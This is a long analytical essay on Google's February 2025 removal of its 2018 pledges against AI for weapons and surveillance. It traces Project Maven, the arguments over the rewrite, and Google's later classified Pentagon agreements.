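# Google's removal of its pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance, February 2025

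## What Google promised in 2018 and what it removed in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles, its public statement of how it develops and sells artificial intelligence. It deleted a list of four kinds of application that it had promised in June 2018 not to pursue: weapons, some forms of surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses contrary to international law and human rights. The new text relies instead on a general rule that Google may go ahead with a project if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

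### Project Maven and the staff protest

The 2018 list came out of a dispute over one contract with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense). Bob Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Work wanted software that would detect objects in drone video, classify them and raise alerts, starting with footage from the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts had millions of hours of such video and could not keep up. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, said in a talk reported in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that the software would look for 38 classes of object. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The project fell between intelligence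 and weapons work from the start. Cukor said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but in the same talk spoke of helping "weapon systems to detect objects".

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as a way of concealing Google's role. The contract was small for a company of Google's size. One official told staff it was worth $9 million, and an internal email gave a possible value of $15 million, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018). But a Google official in Washington expected Maven to grow to $250 million a year, and some in the company hoped it would lead to far larger cloud contracts.

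The technology site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, and by April more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition against it, according to Fortune (2018). Their letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reprinted in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, demanded that Google cancel Maven and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those tasks. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that Google would let the contract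 lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google bought in 2014, once worked under a limit close to what Google's staff wanted. The terms of the sale kept its technology out of military and surveillance applications, as its co-founder Demis Hassabis told Wired in 2015 and The Verge's *Google scraps promise not to develop AI weapons* reported a decade later. The limits Google published for the whole company in 2018 were narrower than DeepMind's.

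### The four prohibitions

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. In the post, Google set out seven objectives, among them safety testing and the avoidance of unfair bias, and then named four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI:

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Given a material risk of harm, Google would proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and with appropriate safety constraints.
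2. Weapons, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. Technology that collects or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Any technology with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The weapons clause covered software that is not itself a weapon only if injury to people was its principal purpose or implementation. An army's payroll system was plainly outside the clause, but whether it covered a tool for finding targets was open to argument. The surveillance clause applied only to surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, which Google did not define. Directly below the list, Google added that it would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas", including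 cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) repeated to customers that Google ruled out AI for "weaponized systems" but would continue to work for the military within that limit. Greene also conceded that Google could not control every downstream use of its technology.

Reporters in 2018 mostly noted the pledge's qualifiers. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported both the ban and Google's promise to keep working with the military, and Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) referred to "many kinds of weapons and surveillance" rather than all of them. By 2025, most coverage omitted the qualifiers. A typical headline was Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or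 surveillance* (2025). The digital-rights group EFF listed the lost limits simply as "weapons" and "surveillance", and Human Rights Watch (2025) wrote that Google had ruled out AI whose primary purpose is surveillance.

Describing Google's 2018 position as a pledge against AI for weapons is close to right, because the company had said without conditions that it was not developing AI for use in them. It is wrong to say that Google also pledged not to build AI for surveillance, since the 2018 list ruled out only surveillance that violated accepted international norms. Within that limit, Google could still build a camera system to help police follow suspects under a court order.

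### What the 2025 text keeps and what it drops

The February 2025 version of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares its clauses with those of the 2018 version.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention |
| Surveillance | Google will not pursue it where it violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
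| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Benefits against risks | An objective for all projects, and a condition inside the clause on overall harm | The first commitment under the first heading |
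| Factors for judging a use | Primary purpose, uniqueness, scale, and the nature of Google's involvement | None |

Google's principles still mention international law and human rights, but with less force. Under the 2018 version, Google had to refuse any project whose purpose contravened them. Since 2025, they have been one of the aims of Google's internal procedures, alongside "user goals" and "social responsibility".

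The balancing test, the rule that benefits must substantially outweigh risks, dates from 2018. The first of Pichai's objectives that year applied it to every project, and it also qualified the clause on overall harm. The clauses on weapons, surveillance and international law had no such condition, so weapons were ruled out however large their benefits. Google removed those clauses in February 2025, and the balancing test now applies to cases they had excluded. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month, called the test "core to these Principles".

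Google had allowed for such a change. Pichai wrote in his post that Google was willing to adapt its approach over time, and a later edition of the 2018 text, also titled *AI Principles*, ended the list of prohibitions with "this list may evolve". The later edition also omitted the paragraph on continuing military work, so anyone who read the Principles there would have seen the prohibitions without Google's explanation of what they still allowed.

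Suppose a military customer wants software to label objects in drone video, which is roughly what Google did for Maven. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer at Google would start with the weapons clause. Because the software is not itself a weapon, the reviewer would ask whether its principal purpose or implementation is to directly facilitate injury. It is not if analysts use the labels to count lorries on a road, but the answer is at least contestable if a crew uses them to decide whom to strike. The surveillance clause would probably not stop the project, since filming a battlefield breaks no obvious international norm. Under the clause on international law, the reviewer would ask about the purpose of the campaign. The reviewer would weigh benefits and risks only after considering these three clauses.

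In 2018, a Google representative told The Verge (*Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*) that Maven was for "non-offensive purposes" and so hypothetically permitted under the Principles, but that it was too close for comfort and the company would probably have stayed out had the Principles existed earlier. By that account, caution about the spirit of the Principles ruled Maven out more than their wording did.

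Under the 2025 text, the reviewer starts by weighing benefits against risks and checks that there is appropriate human oversight. For counting lorries, the two texts probably lead to the same decision. If the customer later asks Google to feed the labels directly into a missile's guidance, the 2018 text would rule the request out. Under the 2025 text, the reviewer would weigh the new request too, and would have to consider the customer's argument that better recognition means fewer civilian deaths.

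### The date of the change

The list was still online on 30 January 2025. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, confirmed this from an Internet Archive copy. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, used screenshots of the earlier page to identify what was missing. Both reports followed Google's 4 February post, *Responsible AI*, by Hassabis, by then Google's head of AI, and James Manyika, its senior vice president for technology and society. They presented the new Principles in the context of global competition over AI and did not mention the deleted list. They kept one of the old factors for judging a use, writing that Google would consider whether a job needed bespoke research or only general-purpose technology. A Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions from Tiku and De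 Vynck about weapons and surveillance. Google also added a dated note at the top of Pichai's 2018 post directing readers to the new version, and left the old text below it.

There is no sign that Google has changed the substance since. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), from February, mentions the 2025 update but no later one. A later copy of Google's web page *Our AI Principles* has the same clauses. In the most recent check, on 24 September 2026, ConductAtlas, a monitoring service that archives companies' terms, recorded the balancing test in identical words (*Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*).

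### What the pledge did while it stood

It is tempting to credit the pledge with ending Google's part in Maven, but the dates run the other way. Greene announced the decision before the Principles existed, under pressure from staff, and Google still served out the contract. (Pressure of that kind has not always worked: Fortune (2026) quoted a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.)

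The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, is a better test. Google dropped out of the bidding in October 2018. A spokesman said that Google "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications, the South China Morning Post reported. Google also said that it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. The same week, Google executive Aileen Black said that the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to several suppliers (Edwards, 2018).

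The Principles were one of three obstacles, and outsiders cannot tell whether they would have been enough on their own. The objection to a single supplier may also have come partly from the Principles, because a company that hosts everything has to host the weapons programmes too, whereas one of several suppliers can leave those to a competitor.

Later events fit that reading, but they also fit a less flattering one, that the certifications and the contract's structure had been the real difficulty. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on 7 December 2022, according to its information systems agency, DISA. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that the new cloud was to give military personnel access to unclassified, secret and top-secret data. The often-quoted $9 billion is a ceiling,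 and HSToday noted that the Pentagon committed no money at the award. Google's four prohibitions were in force throughout and did not keep it out of the programme, though they may have affected which orders it accepted.

Google's work for Israel is harder to judge against the 2018 list. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said that its work for that government was not directed at military workloads "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Yet in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Google employees rushed to give the Israeli military more access to AI tools, and one warned that Israel might turn to Amazon if Google refused, according to internal documents. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) cites the newspaper's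 earlier reporting on those documents. Whether the added access breached the 2018 list depends on what the military did with the tools.

The same article contains the most specific allegation that Google broke its pledge. In August 2025 a former employee filed a confidential complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and The Washington Post reviewed the complaint and the attached internal documents. In July 2024 someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud support for help making Gemini, Google's AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli firm that the former Google employee describes as a military contractor. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer later said the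 fault had resolved itself.

This case closely resembles the drone-video one. Google said that it had given standard help-desk information, and that an account spending less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI could not make "meaningful" use of it. It did not rely on the wording of the weapons clause. Google's list price for tracking objects in video, on a separate product, is 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 minutes, so $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage on top of the free allowance. That is far less than a drone fleet produces but enough to test a tool, so the low spending supports Google's defence less than it seems to. The former employee also linked the request to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence, and the regulator has not said whether it is investigating. Based on what is public, the documents support the claim that Google staff helped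 with military object recognition while the pledge stood. They do not show that anyone used the result to attack or unlawfully watch people, which a breach of the weapons or surveillance clause would require.

The complaint shows one practical use of a published prohibition. The former employee argues that Google misled investors by repeating its AI policies in federal filings and then acting against them. If Google answered the same support request today, it would be much harder to find a sentence in the AI Principles that the answer contradicted.

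## The arguments for and against the change

Google defended the rewrite by arguing that both AI and world politics had changed since 2018. Critics replied that neither change required the company to drop promises that outsiders could hold it to.

### Google's published reasoning

Hassabis and Manyika made the case for the change in Google's post of 4 February 2025, below news of a progress report and an updated safety framework for its most capable models. They wrote that AI had moved from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology, nearly as common as mobile phones, on which countless organisations built their own applications. The G7 countries, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks for developing AI safely, and Google now based its progress report on one from NIST, the US standards agency. They also argued that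 countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Google would therefore judge specific work by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

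Google's blog post did not mention the removal of the four prohibitions or explain why its premises required it. When the news agency AFP asked about the removal, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to the same post, according to Fortune (2025).

The claim about general-purpose technology offers the most plausible way to fill the gap. For Maven, Google helped build a tool for one task. Customers today can use a model that Google already sells for many tasks, including summarising a supply list or a list of targets. Because such a model has no principal purpose, a rule based on purpose is hard to apply to it, and Google has to assess each customer and each use. This is a problem with the 2018 wording, but it does not show that fixed prohibitions are unworkable. The weapons clause covered a technology's "implementation" as well as its purpose. Hassabis and Manyika themselves noted that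 Google's terms of use still contain flat prohibitions, such as the one on illegal use, and those apply to general-purpose products.

The point about shared standards is weaker. Hassabis told Axios (2025) about a week after the post that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement is getting harder. The EU's AI Act has some of the strictest rules, but it excludes military applications, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) pointed out. Humanitarian law still applies to those uses and requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid undue collateral damage. But those duties fall first on whoever uses force, whereas the 2018 clause was about what a supplier would agree to build.

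### National security and the defence of democracies

Hassabis gave a fuller defence in interviews. He said in Paris that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was duty bound to help where it was uniquely able to, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). In April, he distinguished commodity AI from AI that Google builds to order in Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). He argued that anyone can use open models such as DeepSeek and Llama for anything, so Google's refusal would not keep comparable technology from an army. When building to order, he said, Google would choose fields in which it was the best in the world. He named cyber defence and biosecurity, and called helping there a moral duty.

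Neither example required the change. In 2018 Pichai had listed cybersecurity among the work Google would continue to do with governments and the military, and none of the four prohibitions ruled out defending a country against a biological attack. Google's *AI and security* (2025), published on 29 January while the old list was still online, also said that industry and government would need to work together to keep America's lead in AI and strengthen national security. A year later Google's position had hardened slightly. Hassabis and Manyika had written that democracies should lead the development of AI, and Google's *Staying Ahead of the Shadows* (2026) said that they "must lead" it.

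Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain and left the company before the Maven protests, argued for weapons work itself. He said he was "very glad" of the change, according to Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Ng told an audience made up largely of veterans that service members were willing to shed blood for the country, and asked how an American company could refuse to help them. He expected AI drones to "completely revolutionize the battlefield" and thought American safety depended on keeping up with China. Ng's company DeepLearning.AI argued in its newsletter, in *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, that contractors such as Anduril, Northrop Grumman and Palantir stepped in while Google stayed out of military AI, and that refusing to engage "doesn't make the risks go away".

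This is a better argument for removing the weapons clause than anything Google published, because it addresses the clause directly. If a democracy may defend itself with weapons, someone has to make them, and it is hard to say why the companies with the best technology should be excluded. British MPs had made a related military case a month before the change, arguing that the war in Ukraine had shown AI to offer "serious military advantage", as BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* reported. At least one supporter has a financial interest. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, lobbies Washington to buy AI drones, and his company White Stork may end up supplying them.

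Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, argued in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that even if the free world would lose to authoritarian states without autonomous weapons, a company could still supply AI for some military uses and refuse others under published rules. In his view, the need to help a democracy does not settle which kinds of help to give, or whether the customer alone should decide.

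Critics also feared the effect on competitors. In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Human Rights Watch predicted a "race to the bottom". Hassabis had partly conceded this danger when he told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He would presumably answer that the race will go on whether or not Google holds back. Google's principles alone cannot settle whether that is true, because it depends on how competitors and governments behave.

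### What outsiders can check

The most common complaint in February 2025 was that the new principles were vague. The US privacy group EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that "imprecise commitments" had replaced the old promises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". A promise not to build weapons can be checked against a company's products, but it is much harder to show that the company has failed to align its oversight with international law.

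Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, ran into this difficulty when they wrote to Pichai on 19 February. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), they put seven questions and asked for written answers by 7 March:

1. Why had Google revised the Principles, and in particular removed the limits on weapons and surveillance?
2. Was it developing, or had it deployed, any AI product that could be considered a weapon?
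3. Did it have any that could be used for surveillance in violation of internationally accepted norms?
4. Did it have any likely to cause overall harm?
5. How would it uphold its new commitment to human oversight and due diligence?
6. How would it test and monitor its systems to limit harm and unfair bias?
7. Would it consult workers, experts and affected communities before any work that conflicted with the 2018 principles?

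The senators used the wording Google had just deleted to ask about its existing products, and Google could have answered each of those questions with a yes or a no. They could only ask for "a detailed description" when it came to the new commitments. It is unclear whether Google replied. It had already declined to answer The Washington Post's questions about weapons and surveillance, and it did not respond when Computer Weekly asked, for its article *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, whether it would limit how customers used its AI.

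Google argues that its internal review process can replace the list of prohibited uses. Hassabis told Axios that he was "very comfortable" that the company had the right committees and senior people to think through difficult trade-offs. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he said. He again said he was "very comfortable" at a Google DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, adding that it was "incumbent on us" to work with democratically elected governments, according to Claw Times, which summarised a Business Insider report based on a recording. Tom Lue, the laboratory's vice-president of global affairs, told the same meeting that it had a "robust process" for checking defence partnerships against the AI Principles, and that the "north star" was whether benefits substantially exceeded risks. Staff also heard that the laboratory was "leaning more" into national security work, a phrase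 that Claw Times attributed to Hassabis and Telecomlive's *As Google strengthens partnership with Pentagon* attributed to Lue.

A good committee might reject a harmful use that nobody thought of in 2018 and that a list would therefore allow. But outsiders have to trust that the committee is good, and senior people leave their posts. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start a company, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported.

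The critics somewhat overstated how easy the old list was to check, since the surveillance norms were undefined and there was a dispute over Google's help with recognising soldiers in aerial video. Human Rights Watch wrote more carefully that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old Principles, but that workers could at least cite them. In September 2022, Google workers and Palestinian activists cited them in protest against Project Nimbus. Google responded by telling Computer Weekly that the contract covered everyday government work such as finance, healthcare and education, and was not directed at highly sensitive or classified workloads. The protest did not end Nimbus, but it gave critics a specific public statement they could later hold Google to.

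### Responsibility for killing, and products now permitted

Some objections concern military AI itself more than the wording of a policy. Human Rights Watch argued that armies using AI rely on incomplete or faulty data and flawed calculations, which puts civilians at greater risk and makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a lethal decision. If software ranked a house as a likely target, an officer approved the strike within a minute, and the house turned out to hold a family, responsibility would be hard to assign because the officer relied on the ranking, the programmers never saw the house, and the data suppliers didn't choose the target. Human approval may not solve the problem, because people tend to defer to automated recommendations and the software can set a pace that leaves little time to question them.

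Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) lists the products Amnesty feared: mass surveillance, drones for "semi-automated signature strikes" (attacks on people picked out by patterns of behaviour rather than by known identity), and software that generates targets to speed up decisions to kill. Matt Mahmoudi, the Amnesty researcher quoted there, said that the change "enables" Google to sell technology for all of these. That is a fair reading of the AI Principles for the drones and the target software, which the weapons clause would probably have excluded as directly facilitating injury. The change is smaller for surveillance, because the old clause already allowed some systems. Mahmoudi gave no evidence that Google planned to sell any of these products.

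Google's best reply on autonomous killing is Hassabis's own record. He told Axios that he still did not think there should be lethal autonomous weapons, though "some countries are building them". As Turner recalled, Hassabis and Google DeepMind signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of such weapons. The rewrite of the AI Principles did not cancel that pledge, but it covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It would not apply to target-generating software if a person approved each strike, the case that most worried Human Rights Watch and Amnesty. In that case, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" but does not define "appropriate".

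Whether these objections count against Google in particular depends on what its refusal would achieve. An army that buys the same software from Palantir has the same accountability problem. If Google refused, its staff would not share responsibility for the deaths, which was much of what the Maven protesters wanted, but the refusal would protect civilians only if the army ended up with less of the technology or a worse version of it.

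### Staff and the motive for the change

Employees also objected to how Google made the decision. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises workers at Google and its parent company, complained that Google had not consulted staff. Employees submitted 93 questions about the change for an all-staff meeting on 12 February 2025, where Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, defended it. Google had published the new text eight days earlier, so the meeting came too late for staff to influence the decision.

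No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign in which Google workers oppose Project Nimbus, saw the change as breaking a bargain with workers. Its *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025) describes the 2018 clauses as concessions that executives had made to workers after Maven. Pichai published the Principles weeks after the Maven protest, which supports this account. Google can answer that it never presented the list as permanent and that management normally sets a company's policy, but neither answer explains why it could not ask workers first.

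The campaign also argued that the motive was money. It said the Pentagon accounted for 90 per cent of the value of US government contracts involving AI, and asked what other reason Google could have for removing the restrictions. It also pointed to Google's retreat from its diversity programmes the same week, which the head of personnel, Fiona Cicconi, had reportedly told staff would protect government contracts from "risk". This is suggestive but indirect evidence of the motive for the AI change, because it concerns a different policy.

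Hassabis came close to acknowledging a commercial reason when he told Perrigo that working with governments also lets Google work with regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Military revenue is less convincing as a full explanation given how much Google spends. On the day of the change, its parent company announced plans to spend $75 billion on AI that year, according to the BBC. The Pentagon cloud contract, which Google shares with three rivals, is worth at most $9 billion in total, or 12 per cent of that amount.

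Political pressure may also have motivated the change, which Google made weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said in an April 2025 interview quoted by Turner that he was "very disappointed". He speculated that Google feared ill-treatment by the administration if it would not make weapons, but stressed that he had no inside information. Contracts, political pressure and sincere concern for democracies could all have played a part, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. The motive matters most for predicting what Google will do next. If Google gave up its limits to win government contracts or favour, it has a reason to interpret its balancing test generously when the same government is the customer.

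### Restoring the pledge or passing a law

Among Google's critics, EPIC wanted the company to honour its earlier commitments, while NYU Stern wanted it to justify the change and set out its safeguards in detail. Amnesty asked Google to reverse the change and asked governments to pass binding rules. Human Rights Watch concluded that Google's ability to drop its own prohibitions so suddenly showed "why voluntary guidelines are not a substitute for regulation and enforceable law".

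Google could delete a restored pledge just as it deleted the original in 2025, and probably would when the pressure was greatest. This weakens the case for restoring the pledge as well as the case for trusting Google. A law would bind Google's competitors too, which addresses the objection that restraint only sends contracts to them.

But the governments that would have to pass such a law often buy the technology themselves. Most countries favour international controls on AI weapons, but the UK, the US and Israel are among the few opposed to binding measures, according to officials and campaigners at a 2024 Vienna conference reported by Computer Weekly. Until that changes, a company's public promise is one of the few limits available. Staff can cite it, and the public can see when the company abandons it, as the reaction in 2025 showed. Amnesty is therefore consistent in calling for Google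 to restore the pledge and for governments to legislate anyway, provided nobody expects the pledge to hold for long on its own.

### Whether a case-by-case rule is a principle

Hassabis argued that there had been no real change. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he told Perrigo, because the fundamental requirement had always been that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner answered, "That's not a principle." In his view, a principle should bind people beforehand, so that they cannot argue their way around it once a project looks worthwhile. Nobody can violate a rule of "I'll decide when I see it". In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner wrote that Hassabis had announced the removal of the prohibitions himself and could not also claim that nothing had changed.

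Turner is right about the history, because the balancing test did not govern weapons before 2025. He goes slightly too far in denying that anyone could violate the test. It requires benefits to "substantially" outweigh risks, so a reviewer who approved a project with benefits barely above its risks would violate it. But only people inside Google see the weighing. Turner also noted that Google cannot weigh uses it does not know about, which is a serious problem if a customer keeps its uses secret.

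The best reply comes from Hassabis, in a passage of his biography *The Infinity Machine* that Turner quotes. Hassabis was describing his failed attempt to secure independent safety oversight for DeepMind within Google, but his reasoning also applies to weapons. He said it is "not realistic to create bright‑line principles years in advance" because the lines will probably end up in the wrong places. He had come to prefer earning trust and having a say when a decision arises. The 2018 weapons clause illustrates the risk of misplaced lines, since it could have barred a targeting aid that reliably reduced civilian deaths while allowing a logistics system that kept a brutal campaign supplied.

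Turner replied that someone involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as any board or charter, with less transparency and with shares, friendships and self-image tied to the company. A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong, but it stays the same when a powerful customer is insisting, which is when judgement is least reliable.

Hassabis's objection is also a better argument for revising the pledge than for removing it. Turner drafted two narrower standards for Google, one requiring human control over each use of force and the other barring the use of AI to profile people who are not already under investigation. He exempted defences against incoming munitions and allowed Google to retire the standards if Congress passed substantial legislation. Google could have replaced its pledge with similar standards in February 2025, which would have required it to tell the public which military uses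 it still refused.

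## Google's military work since the change, and its staff's response

Google's work for the Pentagon since February 2025 is the best available evidence of whether the balancing test restrains the company. Within fifteen months of rewriting its principles, Google had agreed to supply its main AI model for classified military use and had pulled out of a project on drone swarms.

### From a capped contract to classified networks

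On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the contracts were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a task over several steps with some independence. The office's head, Doug Matty, listed warfighting, intelligence and business systems among the areas of use. The contract ceiling does not show how much Google has earned.

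In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel AI models for unclassified work, with Google's Gemini as the first model. More than 1.3 million people had used the platform by 1 May 2026, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. That figure covers the whole platform, so it does not show how many people used Gemini or what they used it for.

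Google amended its existing Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026 to extend Gemini to classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Four days later the Pentagon announced agreements of this kind with eight companies, including Google. It said they would help make the US military "an AI-first fighting force" and would "augment warfighter decision-making". Google gave milder examples in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026), citing logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. Both descriptions can be true, since the same model can schedule lorry repairs and summarise intelligence for an air strike.

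### The reported terms

The Information, a technology news site, first reported what Google had agreed to. Four terms matter most:

1. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".
2. Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
3. Google must help to modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request.
4. Neither domestic mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight are an intended use of the AI, and it "should not" serve either purpose.

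Officials have confirmed only the first of the four. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the agreement includes the "lawful use" language, and the announcement of 1 May refers to "lawful operational use". The public knows the other three only through press reports. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that The Information relied on a single anonymous source and that Google had never confirmed the specific terms of its Pentagon work. The full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

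Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter of 6 July to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that his department had disclosed nothing of substance about the contracts beyond the "lawful" standard. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and whether their terms were identical.

### Whether "should not" binds anyone

The fourth term is the only one that resembles the prohibitions Google deleted in 2025. Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" or "must not" to create a duty, while "should not" usually expresses a recommendation. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), experts say the wording puts the Pentagon under no enforceable obligation. Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

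Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, compared Google's reported terms with OpenAI's. Bullock thought OpenAI had obtained some kind of contractual guarantee against certain domestic mass surveillance, though other parts of its contract might undermine it. Google, in Bullock's view, had no such guarantee and would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

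Google has not publicly argued that the sentence is enforceable. Its spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The spokesperson also said that providing access to Google's commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. Pentagon officials say they want neither of the disputed uses, which supports Google's claim of a consensus. But they refuse to let a supplier have the final say, so the consensus protects people only as long as the Pentagon agrees with it.

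Firmer wording would still have left gaps. The only surveillance the term covers is domestic. Even within the US, the authorities can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which legal experts told Nolan could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. On weapons, the limit depends on what counts as "appropriate". The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides what is appropriate and whether it plans to change the directive. No US law forbids the military to use lethal autonomous weapons, so a use could satisfy the "lawful" standard with very little human involvement.

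The immediate danger of Gemini steering a weapon was probably small. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the agreement told Nolan in May that such models were too slow and large to run on something like a drone. The researcher was more worried about the precedent, because terms that Google accepts for today's models will be hard to tighten for better ones. A model on an office computer can also help choose targets.

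### The drone-swarm withdrawal

The strongest evidence for Google's review process comes from two months before the amendment. Google had been taking part in a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build technology that converts spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. On 11 February 2026 it told the government it would not continue, citing a lack of resources. Bloomberg then found from internal records that the withdrawal had followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

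If the review was the cause, Google gave up weapons-related work even though no published rule required it to. Even Turner took the episode as a sign that the company's ethics review sometimes affects what it does. But the reported records show only the order of events, and the shortage of resources may have been real. Google's official explanation also kept the public from learning which military work it will refuse. When it left the JEDI bidding in 2018, it openly cited its AI Principles, so anyone could later hold it to that reasoning.

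The challenge was also easy for a reviewer to assess, because its organisers had said they wanted a system that would let a soldier direct drones by voice. The reviewer could decide whether Google should help build that. Under the April agreement, however, the Pentagon does not have to describe a use to Google before starting it.

### Weighing uses that Google cannot see

Google can still apply the balancing test to the agreement as a whole. A reviewer might weigh faster translation, better maintenance and stronger cyber defence against the risk that some unit relies on Gemini to pick targets and gets them wrong, and conclude that the benefits are far larger. Companies that sell lorries or spreadsheets to armies make a similar judgement, but Google's reviewer has to guess in advance how the military will use the model.

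A customer might first want software to label objects in drone video and later want to feed the labels into a missile's guidance. If the customer needs Google's help with the second step, Google has a second chance to refuse. But a customer using a general-purpose model on a classified network may not need to ask. Google might learn of the new use if one of its safety filters blocked it and the government wanted the filter changed, but the reported terms would then require Google to help.

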